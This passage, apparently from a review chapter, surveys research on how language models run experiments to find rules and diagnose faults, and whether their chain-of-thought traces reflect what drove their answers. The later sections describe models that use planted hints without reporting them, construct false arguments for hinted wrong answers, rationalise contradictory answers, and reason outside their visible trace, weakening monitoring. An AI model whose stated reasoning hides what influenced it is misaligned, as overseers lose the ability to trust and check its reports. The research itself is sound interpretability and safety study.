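A player can also go wrong by running only tests that should succeed if the current guess is right. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in 1960. He told people that 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might try 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, and hear yes each time. But the rule was any three rising numbers, so triples that fit the guess can't show that it is wrong. Trying 1-2-3 would show this, because the guess predicts a no and the answer is yes.

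This habit is a form of confirmation bias. Wason measured it by dividing the number of tests that conflicted with a person's current guess by the number that fitted it. Of 29 people, the six whose first answer was right had an average ratio of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the rest.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven models a version of this game with varied rules. Every model ran more tests that fitted its guess than tests that conflicted with it, and models with a higher ratio generally found the rule more often. But turning reasoning on did not help by raising the ratio:

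| Model | Success without reasoning | With reasoning | Ratio without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With reasoning, the models ran more one-sided tests but found the rule more often, presumably because they made better guesses from the results they had.

The ratio is also an imperfect measure of how good a test is. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that a test can fit a guess and still refute it. If the guess is "rising numbers" and the rule is "rising even numbers", then 1-2-3 fits the guess but breaks the rule, which shows that the guess is wrong. This matters less here, because Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules. Information gain avoids this problem, but calculating it requires a complete list of hypotheses, which exists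 for a blicket machine but not for rules about numbers in general.

Two prompts borrowed from research on people reduced the bias. One asks the model to track both the rule and its opposite. The other asks the model to pick one property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. Averaged over both prompts, the success rate of models that wrote reasoning traces rose from 42% to 56%. Without reasoning traces, the average success rate rose from 19% to 25% with the second prompt and fell to 13% with the first.

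The habit can carry over to another task. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to imitate the tests the models had proposed under the second prompt, but left the prompt out. The trained models did better on blickets, though not as well as with the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model also became better at revising wrong answers to competition math problems. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of the 2025 AIME, up from 33% before the training.

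### Repairing a system without finding its fault

A blicket machine has few parts, and the only task is to find its rule. In practice, people often experiment to fix something that has gone wrong. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built a task that scores the repair separately from the diagnosis in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*.

A program invents an organism with 20 genes, named G001 to G020, which raise or lower one another's activity. Three outside signals also act on the genes, and their activity determines three measurable traits. The organism has one fault: a gene stuck high, a gene stuck low, or a signal that is always on. This fault pushes at least one trait outside its healthy range.

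The model can run 31 experiments, enough to try every gene once with a few left over. It can block, boost or dampen a gene, or switch on a signal, and then it sees the three traits. After exploring, it predicts the results of two new interventions and commits to a diagnosis. It can test a repair only after that, so it can't find a repair by trial and error and then make up a matching diagnosis.

The names are invented, so models can't recall the answers, but general knowledge of biology could still help them. *LUCA* (2026), a more detailed description of the task by the same researchers, tested this by reversing every effect in 20 organisms, so that activators became inhibitors and vice versa. Six of seven models predicted traits about equally well on the original and reversed organisms, and the seventh did better on the reversed ones. The models therefore seem to have learned from their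 experiments, at least for predictions. The researchers did not run this check on diagnosis.

The table shows the main results for 20 organisms of medium difficulty. A diagnosis that names the right gene but the wrong kind of fault earns half credit.

| Model | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
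| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |

These figures are rough because there were only 20 organisms. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's diagnosis score, for example, runs from 31% to 79%. GPT-4o's repair score isn't evidence of skill, because doing nothing scored 15%. This can happen because, in a few organisms, the faulty trait is so close to its healthy range that noise can push it inside. But the gap is far too large to be due to chance for Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.

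In one session on an easier organism, Opus 4.6 made a perfect repair from a wrong diagnosis. It first blocked the genes in groups of five, and the faulty trait changed with two of the four groups. It then tested genes one at a time and, after 21 experiments, concluded that G012 was stuck high. Blocking G012 brought every trait back to normal, but G012 had been working properly. The actual fault was that G018 was stuck low, and blocking G012 had compensated for it.

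Repairing a faulty organism is easier than diagnosing it, because the model experiments on that same organism and can repeat, as its repair, any experiment that happens to bring the traits back to normal. Every organism has at least one repair that involves a single gene or signal. A high repair score is therefore weak evidence that a model has worked out how the system functions.

### Where the diagnosis goes wrong

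The limits of the available experiments explain only a small part of the models' failure to find the right fault. Gogleva and colleagues simulated every possible fault in 60 organisms of three levels of difficulty. In 14 organisms, no other fault would have produced similar traits at the start, and the models found the right fault in 31% of sessions. In another 39, other faults would have produced similar traits, but the available experiments could distinguish between them, and the models succeeded in 30% of sessions. In the remaining seven, the experiments could not distinguish between them, and the models succeeded in 12% of sessions.

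In 91% of the relevant sessions, a model ran an experiment whose result distinguished the true fault from a rival, but the diagnosis was correct in only 30% of sessions on the 39 organisms. The 91% figure is weak evidence of skill in choosing experiments, because on average about 12 of the 63 possible interventions could separate the true fault from some rival, and a model that ran 20 at random would usually include one of them. In 15 of the 39 organisms, a model also needed a separate experiment for each rival.

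Next, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models easier versions of the problem. In the easiest, the prompt included two candidate faults, the reading each would produce in one experiment, and the actual reading. All seven models picked the right fault in 97–100% of cases. When given a working hypothesis that the reading contradicted, they abandoned it in 94–100% of cases. They were much worse at recognizing a reading that favored neither fault, calling it inconclusive in only 30–53% of their answers.

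The researchers then showed each model the full record of an investigation, typically 22 experiments long, for each of 43 organisms. Nearly all the records came from Opus 4.6. In one version of the prompt, the researchers named two candidate faults and listed the traits each would produce in every experiment. In another, they named the candidates without these predictions, and in a third, they asked for the fault without naming candidates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column shows how each model did when it investigated the same organisms itself.

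| Model | Candidates and predictions | Candidates only | No candidates | Own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 65 | 58 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58 | 47 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 70 | 49 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 74 | 37 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 91 | 56 | 42 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95 | 51 | 51 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88 | 53 | 77 | 26 |

Removing the predictions causes the biggest drop in accuracy, taking several models close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same happened with records from Qwen 3.5. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the models can find and read decisive evidence but struggle to work out what each fault would produce. This step requires a causal model of the organism. For example, predicting what blocking G012 would do if G018 were stuck low requires knowing how the two genes affect each other and the traits.

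In one session, the model wrongly diagnosed a fault in G008. Before it committed to that diagnosis, its single-gene experiments kept coming out closer to what the true fault would produce, though none was decisive. Its 22nd experiment, run after it had committed, was decisive because one trait came out at 0.60, whereas a fault in G008 would have produced 0.79.

This conclusion calls for caution because the predictions came from a simulator that contains the true network, so they gave the models information as well as saving them work. Different networks can fit the same 22 experiments, so even a perfect reasoner might not have been able to derive all the predictions. The models also had at most 1,024 tokens per answer, far fewer than reasoning models often use on hard problems, so longer written reasoning might have closed some of the gap.

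Qwen 3.5's scores are also hard to explain. It named the fault correctly in 77% of cases when choosing among all the genes and signals, but in only 53% when choosing between two candidates, which should be at least as easy. With 43 organisms, part of this difference could be chance. The plausible wrong candidate may also have misled the model.

The last two columns suggest that the weaker models missed faults both because their experiments gave them poor evidence and because they used it poorly. GPT-4o identified 9% of faults from its own experiments and 37% from Opus 4.6's, and five of the other models also did better with Opus 4.6's records. GPT-4o ran only about seven experiments per session and tried a quarter of the genes.

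### Testing in both directions

The model both blocked and boosted the faulty gene far more often in successful investigations than in unsuccessful ones. This might help because blocking a gene changes little if the gene is stuck low or if it doesn't affect the trait, and boosting it can tell these two cases apart.

But the link could also run the other way. A model that already suspects the right gene will probably test it again, and the obvious next test is the opposite one. The suspicion would then explain both the second test and the correct diagnosis. Gogleva and colleagues call two-way testing a correlate of success, and their comparison of models doesn't support a stronger claim. Opus 4.6 had the best diagnoses and the lowest rate of two-way testing, at 20%. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate, at 43%, but diagnosed far fewer faults. A scripted procedure that systematically blocks and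 boosts genes diagnosed only 10% of the medium organisms.

Settling the matter would require an intervention. A program could force a second, opposite test of every suspected gene in a random half of the sessions, and remove another experiment to keep the budget equal.

### When a good experiment is hard to hit by chance

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about where models fail. Its agents have to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with random names. If A affects B and B affects the outcome, changing A alone changes the outcome whether or not A is a direct cause. To find out whether it is, the agent has to hold B fixed while it changes A.

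Agents rarely ran properly controlled experiments. Across 13 models and 3,802 runs with linear effects, 94.4% of attributable errors occurred before the agent had made any comparison that isolated the effect. With 125 times the budget, success rose from 17% to 78%, but even then only 15% of runs included a properly controlled experiment. Agents mostly used the larger budget to test more variables. When the researchers supplied data from controlled experiments, one mid-range model found the right causes in 14 of 15 systems, compared with nine when it was given the same amount of poorly controlled data.

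These findings are compatible with those from the gene networks, where roughly one intervention in five separates the rival faults. Agents there find the evidence without much planning, and the difficulty is in using it. A controlled experiment on a direct cause, by contrast, hardly ever happens by accident. An agent that never runs one can't misread its result, so the 94.4% figure doesn't show that the agents would have drawn the right conclusions.

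Some of the failures came from poor data analysis rather than poor experimental design. All the variables were visible and the effects were linear, so agents could also have separated direct from indirect causes statistically, without an experiment. In 80% of the linear runs that stored observational data, agents had collected enough of it to do this but didn't do the calculation. Giving them basic statistical tools helped considerably. When given a written five-step procedure, three models ran controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted, but their final results were still worse than those of stronger models.

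### Newer models

The seven models in the gene study were no longer the strongest when it appeared in November 2026. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a different task. The agent has to repair a production system whose output has dropped, such as a greenhouse or a data center, and give a causal account of the problem. It has about 25 controls and 15 experiments, and between turns it keeps only its own notes and the stored data. *ACED* also scores the repair and the account separately. The repair has to recover at least 90% of the improvement that the best repair would bring. The account has to identify the signal that marks the hidden cause, the misleading correlations and the direction in which each useful control works.

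| Model | Repaired | Repaired with an adequate account |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 17% |

All three models sometimes repaired a system without explaining it properly. This happened in about a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's repairs and about half of Claude Opus 5.5's. The gap between repairing and explaining looks smaller than in the gene study, but the two tasks are too different for this to show progress. A repair is harder to find by chance here because it needs the right dose as well as the right control. Agents that tried a working repair almost always recommended it, so the main difficulty was finding one.

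How well a model answered causal questions was a poor predictor of how well it investigated. Chen and colleagues also gave the models questions that specified which effect to examine, and let them collect data to answer them. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% of these questions right in one setup but passed both checks in fewer than 4% of the broken systems. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, got 62% of the questions right in the same setup.

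Some of the broken systems have two controls that work mainly in combination, a counterpart of the "all" rule. GPT-6 Astra repaired 61% of these and GPT-6.1 Sol 50%, but Claude Opus 5.5 only 3%. No model did well when two independent causes each explained part of the loss. Correcting one cause brings only a partial improvement, and the agent has to keep looking for the other. GPT-6 Astra repaired 6% of these systems, Claude Opus 5.5 2%, and GPT-6.1 Sol none.

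## Whether the answer depends on the reasoning shown

When GPT-6 Astra repairs a failing greenhouse and adequately explains the fault, the explanation may have guided the repair, or the model may have found the repair in some other way and written the explanation alongside it. Correct steps followed by a correct answer are consistent with both possibilities. A reasoning trace can have three distinct properties: the answer depends on it, it describes what influenced the answer, and its steps are valid, meaning that each follows from the problem and the steps before it.

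### Three properties that can come apart

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) uses a simple question as an example: is the product of the two smallest prime numbers greater than their sum? The primes are 2 and 3, and 6 is greater than 5, so the answer is yes. Any of the three properties can hold without the other two:

- *Valid steps only.* The model writes out this calculation without a mistake. However, it says yes to every question about prime numbers, so it would have said yes after any trace, and the trace doesn't mention this habit.
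- *Dependence only.* A note from the user claims that the answer is no. The note leads the model to miscalculate the sum as 7, so it finds that 6 is smaller and answers no. It would have answered yes if the trace had given the sum as 5. The trace never mentions the note.
- *Reporting only.* The model writes that it will say yes because the user's note does, and adds that 2 + 3 = 23. The note affects the answer directly, so the model would have said yes whatever it wrote.

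The habit of saying yes comes from the paper, and the cases with the note are invented. A later version, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), counts a trace as faithful if it identifies every factor that mattered to the answer and correctly describes how those factors led to it. This definition requires both dependence and reporting, but it does not strictly require valid steps.

### Changing the steps and watching the answer

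A model picks each token of its answer according to

p(next token | question, trace, answer so far)

The question is still in the model's context when it produces the answer, so nothing guarantees that the answer comes from the reasoning trace, as *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) points out. In a causal graph, one arrow runs from the question to the trace, one from the trace to the answer, and one directly from the question to the answer. Even if only the direct arrow affects the answer, the trace and the answer will usually agree because both depend on the question, just as a low barometer reading and a storm occur together because low pressure causes both. Testing whether the answer depends on the trace therefore requires changing the trace from outside and checking whether the answer changes.

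Lanham and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut reasoning traces off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If further sentences no longer changed the answer, the model had evidently already reached it, and those sentences were post hoc.

Lanham and colleagues warned that post-hoc reasoning is not always unfaithful. A model might, for example, reach an answer internally and then accurately describe how it did so. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that post-hoc and unfaithful reasoning occur under different conditions. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace when they already strongly favored that answer, while unfaithful traces were more common when their initial preference was weak.

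Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked how likely reasoning models were to give each answer as their traces went on. The models typically moved between tentative guesses and then became confident in one answer, often within a single step and well before the trace ended. Later steps left the probability of that answer unchanged. The answer can therefore depend on only part of a trace. But a step that checks for mistakes and finds none also leaves the probability unchanged, even if it would have caught a mistake had there been one. Researchers have to plant a mistake to find out whether the later steps would catch it.

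### Recovering from a planted error

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted a made-up rule about multiplying by 9 into a model's reasoning trace on a math problem. The problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original number. The answer is 64, because 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. The model wrote that the inserted rule was not quite right and went back to the condition in the question.

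They tested nine open reasoning models on 600 math, 231 science and 326 logic problems, with seven kinds of change:

- a correct step written by another model
- the whole trace so far in different words
- random characters
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- a made-up fact
- the opening of a trace about something else

They made each change at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the original trace, and removed everything after it. The model then continued eight times, and they counted a recovery if at least five attempts reached the right answer. Most models recovered almost every time. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often.

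In a further experiment, a different model continued the reasoning after a change 30% of the way through. QwQ-32B recovered in 97–99% of cases and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen in 65–68%, regardless of which of three models had written the opening. The ability of the continuing model made a difference of about thirty percentage points, compared with about two for the source of the early steps.

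These results do not show that the answers were independent of the written reasoning. The models kept writing after each change, and their answers may have depended on the new steps. All nine models had also already solved these problems, so they could presumably often replace a single altered step easily by starting again from the question.

Rewording the trace without changing its content did the most consistent harm. It also removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt, compared with under 8% of the sentences that models wrote after a reworded passage. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter traces. The other changes made doubt more frequent for about five sentences, and von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery.

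Traces that ended in the right answer contained only slightly more doubt than other traces, which is weak evidence by itself. Adding the word "Wait" after the change was a better test. On logic problems, this raised the recovery rate by 20.5 points when an unrelated trace had interrupted the model early on, but by at most about three points after any other kind of change. Doubt may therefore mainly help a model return to the right topic. Whatever the explanation, the answers depended partly on the style of the trace, whereas rewording a proof does not affect its validity.

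### What recovery can mean

A model that recovers from a planted error may have checked the step and rejected it, which would mean it was using its trace carefully, or it may never have relied on the step. *CoT Is Not Explainability* illustrates the second possibility with a trace that gives the sum of two primes as 23 and then compares 6 with 5. The 5 cannot have come from the line that gives 23, so the network must have obtained it another way.

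Other steps may also contain the same information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting a single step and replacing it in various ways all had very similar effects on the answer. The paper attributes this to repetition within traces, which lets a model recover the answer from the remaining steps even without an important one.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to distinguish these outcomes by reading how a model continued after a step in its reasoning was changed. They took traces that had led Gemma-2-9B to a right answer, introduced an error in one step, removed the steps after it and had the model continue. The model could openly correct the error, carry on as if it were not there, or end with a wrong answer. The table gives percentages for school math (GSM8K), exam questions on many subjects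 (MMLU) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Test | Accuracy without changes | Ignored the error | Openly corrected it | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The division between ignoring an error and correcting it is unreliable. Another language model sorted the recoveries, and the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% when Jia and Mu changed its instructions. But two people who sorted 500 cases agreed on 97.4% of them, and they often found no correction where the model had labeled one. Even when the text clearly shows no correction, the network could have checked the error internally.

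Wrong final answers are much easier to identify, and planted errors caused more of them on tests that the model found harder. Changed numbers led to wrong answers in about 4% of cases on school math but 64.5% on one of the harder arithmetic tasks. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the variation they could explain to the task and less than 1% to the kind of error. That seems to understate the effect of the kind of error, because verbal changes on the same arithmetic task caused wrong answers in less than a quarter of cases. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces was less easily misled than Gemma across the tests, which fits the high recovery rates that von Recum and colleagues found.

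When a problem is hard, models may rely more on their written steps, be less able to notice an error, or both. A model with no other way to reach the answer also has nothing to check a step against. But a wrong answer after a planted error doesn't always mean that the model was reasoning through its steps. Some of the inserted text just asserted a wrong answer with great confidence. Among the exam subjects, the damage was greatest for global facts, at 53.7%, and these questions mostly call for recall. A model that answers them wrongly after a planted error may be accepting a claim rather than drawing an inference from it.

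The design of the error therefore matters. For *RFEval* (2026), OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning for each problem, such as a subtle fallacy or a misreading, intended to lead to one specific wrong answer. A validation model and human reviewers then checked these passages. Two reviewers of the same item agreed 85.5% of the time. A model that gives the intended wrong answer probably followed the flaw, whereas a different wrong answer could mean that the strange text merely disrupted its reasoning.

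*CRoS* (2026) avoids false content by shuffling a model's steps, so each step stays the same but the order no longer makes sense. An unchanged answer is ambiguous in this test too, because some steps can be done in any order. In 7 × 26, for example, either 7 × 2 or 7 × 6 can come first.

For causal tasks, swapping one valid causal graph for another, as Sun and colleagues did, is a more informative test because the new graph implies a specific different answer. Qwen3.5-27B usually gave that answer only when the original statements were hidden, so its answers depended more on the graph when those statements were unavailable.

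### Making the answer go through the steps

The way a reasoning trace reads is a poor guide to which steps affected which. Words such as "therefore" and "so" suggest that one step depends on another, and *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compares these stated links with the measured influence of one step on another. Researchers measure influence by hiding an earlier step from the network and seeing how much the probabilities of the words in a later step change. On competition math, this measure predicted the stated links in QwQ-32B's traces no better than a rule that linked each step to the ones nearest to it. Repetition could account for some of the mismatch, because hiding a step changes little if another step contains the same result.

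*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for whole traces. It measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on each earlier step and compares this with the steps a reader would need to justify a later step. A trace scores well if the model relies on the steps that logically support its conclusion rather than on other steps.

Another approach is to restrict what the model sees, so that each step has to use the results it is supposed to use. *Causal Chain of Thought* (Gjoreski, 2026) does this with a method called CausalCoT, which breaks a problem into small questions, arranges them in a graph without loops, and has the model answer each one in a separate prompt containing only the results it directly needs.

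CausalCoT removes the question's direct effect on the answer, so the question can affect the answer only through the reasoning steps. For 7 × 26, the last question is 140 + 42, and the model answering it is not given 7 or 26. If someone changes 140 to 150, the answer should become 192. In an ordinary trace, the model still has the original problem and may answer 182 anyway.

Gjoreski reports that with one method, changes to intermediate steps affected later results more often than with the strongest competing method, by 12 percentage points on average and by up to 21. Accuracy stayed competitive. When someone corrected one result, the results that depended on it changed predictably.

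This gain concerns a different way of generating answers, so it doesn't show how far ordinary traces determine the answers that follow them. Isolating the questions also can't make a step depend on its input if the model already knows the result. Suppose one question asks for the capital of France and the next asks for the climate of the city named. If the second question also mentions France, the model can ignore the city it was given and answer from memory. Finally, a hint or a bias could influence which questions are chosen without appearing in any of the answers.

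### Influences that the trace leaves out

An answer can depend on every step of its trace and still have a cause that the trace doesn't report. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a trace in which the model first calculates a length of 30 cm. After a line with a different figure appears, the model may copy that figure into the same step and conclude 32 cm from it, without mentioning where the figure came from.

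In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic measured how often this happens in two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. It gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints said that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, and others put the answer in what looked like metadata. In one example, Claude answered D without the hint and C when the metadata pointed to C. The hint was the only difference between the prompts, so a switch toward the hinted answer indicates that the model used it. Models choose their words partly at random, so a single switch could be chance, but chance can't explain a consistent pattern of switches.

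The researchers then checked whether the traces mentioned the hints the models had used. Claude's did so in 25% of cases and R1's in 39%. When the hint came with a message about unauthorized access to the system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In a related experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Many traces instead contained arguments for the wrong answer. For example, if a hint pointed to fish, a model asked which of four things raises cancer risk might explain at length why the answer is fish.

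The hint experiment shows that a trace can leave out the hint, but it doesn't show that the trace had no effect. A hint could lead a model to write an argument for C, and the argument could then lead it to answer C. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness, because a trace compresses a lot of parallel computation into a sequence of sentences and has to leave things out. They applied other tests of faithfulness to traces that had failed the hint test on questions requiring several linked facts. Many passed, including more than half in some models.

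This disagreement is partly about what a trace is for. A trace that omits the hint may still contain steps that the answer depends on, and Zaman and Srivastava are right that the hint test alone can't rule this out. But removing the hint changes the answer, so a reader who wants to predict the model's behavior needs to know about it, and leaving it out is more serious than leaving out a detail.

### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

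Models' stated reasoning also leaves out influences that researchers did not plant. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, giving a plausible argument each time. Answering yes to both is always a contradiction, and answering no to both is correct only if X and Y are equal.

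Arcuschin and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that some models lean toward "yes" or "no" on certain questions and then write reasons to fit. The models did this systematically, so random slips can't explain the pattern. The rate was up to 13% in publicly available commercial models. It was 0.37% in DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on, the lowest rate they report.

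Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus did very well on this test and badly on the hint test. The results are compatible because the tests detect different things, and neither gives an overall rate of faithfulness. The reversed questions reveal an influence only if it is strong enough to produce a contradiction, so a model could rely on an unreported habit in many other answers and still be consistent. The 25% in the hint experiment covers only cases in which researchers had introduced a strong influence and the model had used it.

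A model that gives two contradictory answers may still have used its trace each time. A leaning toward "yes" might affect which facts the model writes down, and those facts might then determine the answer. At least one of the two traces must contain a mistake or leave something out, but its steps could still have affected the answer.

The same study also found that on hard math problems, models sometimes guessed an answer and then used subtly illogical steps to make it look rigorously proved. Difficult problems therefore don't always force a model to write out the reasoning it actually used.

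### Problems that need written steps

To use a hint, the network only has to detect that the prompt favors C, which it can do in a single pass without writing anything. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a forum post about the hint experiment, argued that the experiment therefore tested just the kind of influence that a trace is most likely to omit. The commenter expected traces to be more informative when the hidden reasoning would have to be more complex. In the same post, the researchers limit their conclusion to settings like theirs, where a model doesn't need a trace to do the task.

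Suppose the hint were a chain of equations whose solution gives the number of the right option. A model that could not solve the equations internally would have to write out the steps to use the hint. Anyone reading the trace would then see that it had used the hint, unless it disguised the calculation. It could also give a false reason for doing the calculation.

The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. Jia and Mu found that planted errors changed answers more often on harder tasks. This suggests that answers to harder tasks depend more on the reasoning shown, but it does not measure whether models report what influenced them. Zaman and Srivastava found that models mention hints much more often when they are allowed to generate more text, so some omissions may come from the test's limit on length rather than a fixed tendency to leave the hint out.

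Anthropic tested the idea more directly by training an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult math and programming problems, which required it to make better use of its trace. At first the model mentioned hints more often, with relative gains of 63% on MMLU and 41% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The rate at which it mentioned hints then leveled off at 28% and 20%, respectively. Learning to rely on a trace for hard problems evidently carried over only a little to reporting hints on questions that didn't need a trace.

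Anthropic found that models were less likely to mention hints on harder questions. This appears to contradict the argument, but a question can be hard without requiring written steps. If a model doesn't know an obscure scientific fact, a trace can't supply it, and copying the hint is no harder than on an easy question. The argument concerns the narrower category of problems that the model can solve only by writing out steps. To test it properly, researchers would have to vary how much work the hint requires while keeping the questions the same. Until then, it is a plausible account of where traces should be most informative, but it has limited support.

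### Answers without a trace

Which problems need written steps depends on the model. In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which examines how the stages of a model's development affect what it can do without a trace. One factor is the perplexity of the base model, the model as it stands after learning to predict text and before any further training. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

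exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If every one of these probabilities were one eighth, the perplexity would be 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Wang, Low and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a trace, and that some changes to network design also help. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its trace contains. Both findings make it riskier to treat a trace as a record of inference, because a more capable model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and a model with more control over its trace can more easily write something that doesn't match its reasoning.

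The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence that low perplexity and the ability to work without a written reasoning trace go together. It also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times. If so, the fixed number of layers would limit Astra's unwritten reasoning less, because the result of one pass could be the starting point of the next before the model writes anything. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that some safety researchers believe Astra already does less of its reasoning in visible text.

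However, a model that can solve a problem without a trace may still use the trace when it writes one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that prompting a model to think aloud moves more of the relevant computation into text, and a strong model may do this even when it doesn't need to. Determining what a trace contributed requires both the model's score without a trace, which shows what it can do internally, and an intervention on the trace, which shows what it relied on in that case.

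On causal tasks, two models can therefore write similar reasoning traces but rely on them to different degrees. Qwen3-14B, for example, found hidden number rules more often when it wrote out its reasoning. A stronger model might work out a rule internally before writing almost the same steps. Its inference could be just as genuine, but it would not depend on the written steps.

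## Pattern matching and abstract inference

Reading a model's reasoning trace is not enough to tell whether it has made an inference. Critics usually contrast inference with pattern matching, in which a model responds to a problem's resemblance to text it has learned from. Both can produce the right answer, so the claim that a model infers can be tested only where the two would lead to different behavior.

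### What inference should predict

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, discuss a simple case. Chicago is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Chicago is still north of Ali, because turning around moves neither of them. Someone who infers this from how compass directions work should meet four criteria:

- *Irrelevant content makes no difference.* The answer should stay the same if a painting replaces Chicago. This rules out answers that depend on associations with a particular word. A model that has memorized the form of the question can still pass.
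- *New structures are manageable.* The solver should cope when the facts are connected in a way it has never met, and not only when the names are new. This rules out a memorized form, but researchers can apply it strictly only if they know the training data.
- *Answers to linked questions agree.* If Chicago is north of Ali, then Ali is south of Chicago, and someone who can predict an effect should also recognize its cause. This rules out a separate stored answer for each question. A solver with a wrong rule can still be perfectly consistent.
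- *The internal process follows the structure.* Some part of the network should respond to "north of" whatever the landmark is, and the answer should depend on that part. This rules out a large collection of shortcuts that happens to pass the other tests.

Meeting one criterion is weak evidence that a model meets the others. GPT-4's correct answers about Quab and Blaong, which counted against the causal parrots thesis, met only the first criterion. The RoBERTa model trained on Corr2Cause failed even that one, because its score fell when the variables were renamed.

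### People and models on everyday causes

Critics who apply these criteria to models often assume that people meet them. Studdiford and Lupyan checked this assumption with 433 short scenes, each with a blank and two possible completions. In some scenes the blank stands for the outcome of an action, and in others for its cause. They tested 46 language models and 142 people, each of whom saw 55 scenes.

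People were right 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-5.2 87%. Gemma 4 12B was right only 61% of the time, but its pattern of errors was the closest of any model's to people's. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question type, its confidence in the right answer correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89.

Both people and models tended to see effects where there were none. They knew that soup on a stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on, but they often said that soup on the table would get warmer too. Yet people did well on the reverse task, where they were told that the soup got colder and had to say where it was. This mismatch is a failure of the third criterion. In a follow-up, people also failed the first criterion. When coffee was on the table, 79% correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

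These errors weren't just lapses of attention. When people in a second group of 70 got a question wrong, they saw it again later in the session, and they often made the same mistake and defended it in writing. Studdiford and Lupyan report that a wrong first answer multiplied the odds of a wrong second answer by 3.8. That figure is hard to interpret because calculating it requires repeating questions that people got right, and the paper describes repeating only the ones they got wrong.

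Some of the "errors" may also be sensible readings. People usually mention a stove in a story because it matters, and stew is more likely than coffee to be near one. The students in Dettki and colleagues' study also allowed for causes that the story left out, while most models took the story literally. Such readings could explain part of the gap between people and the best models, but they are unlikely to explain every effect of changing a word.

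### Disturbing the network

Similar errors can have different origins, so Studdiford and Lupyan looked inside the models. They studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The paper also calls them neurons. To find out what each head responded to, the researchers did the following:

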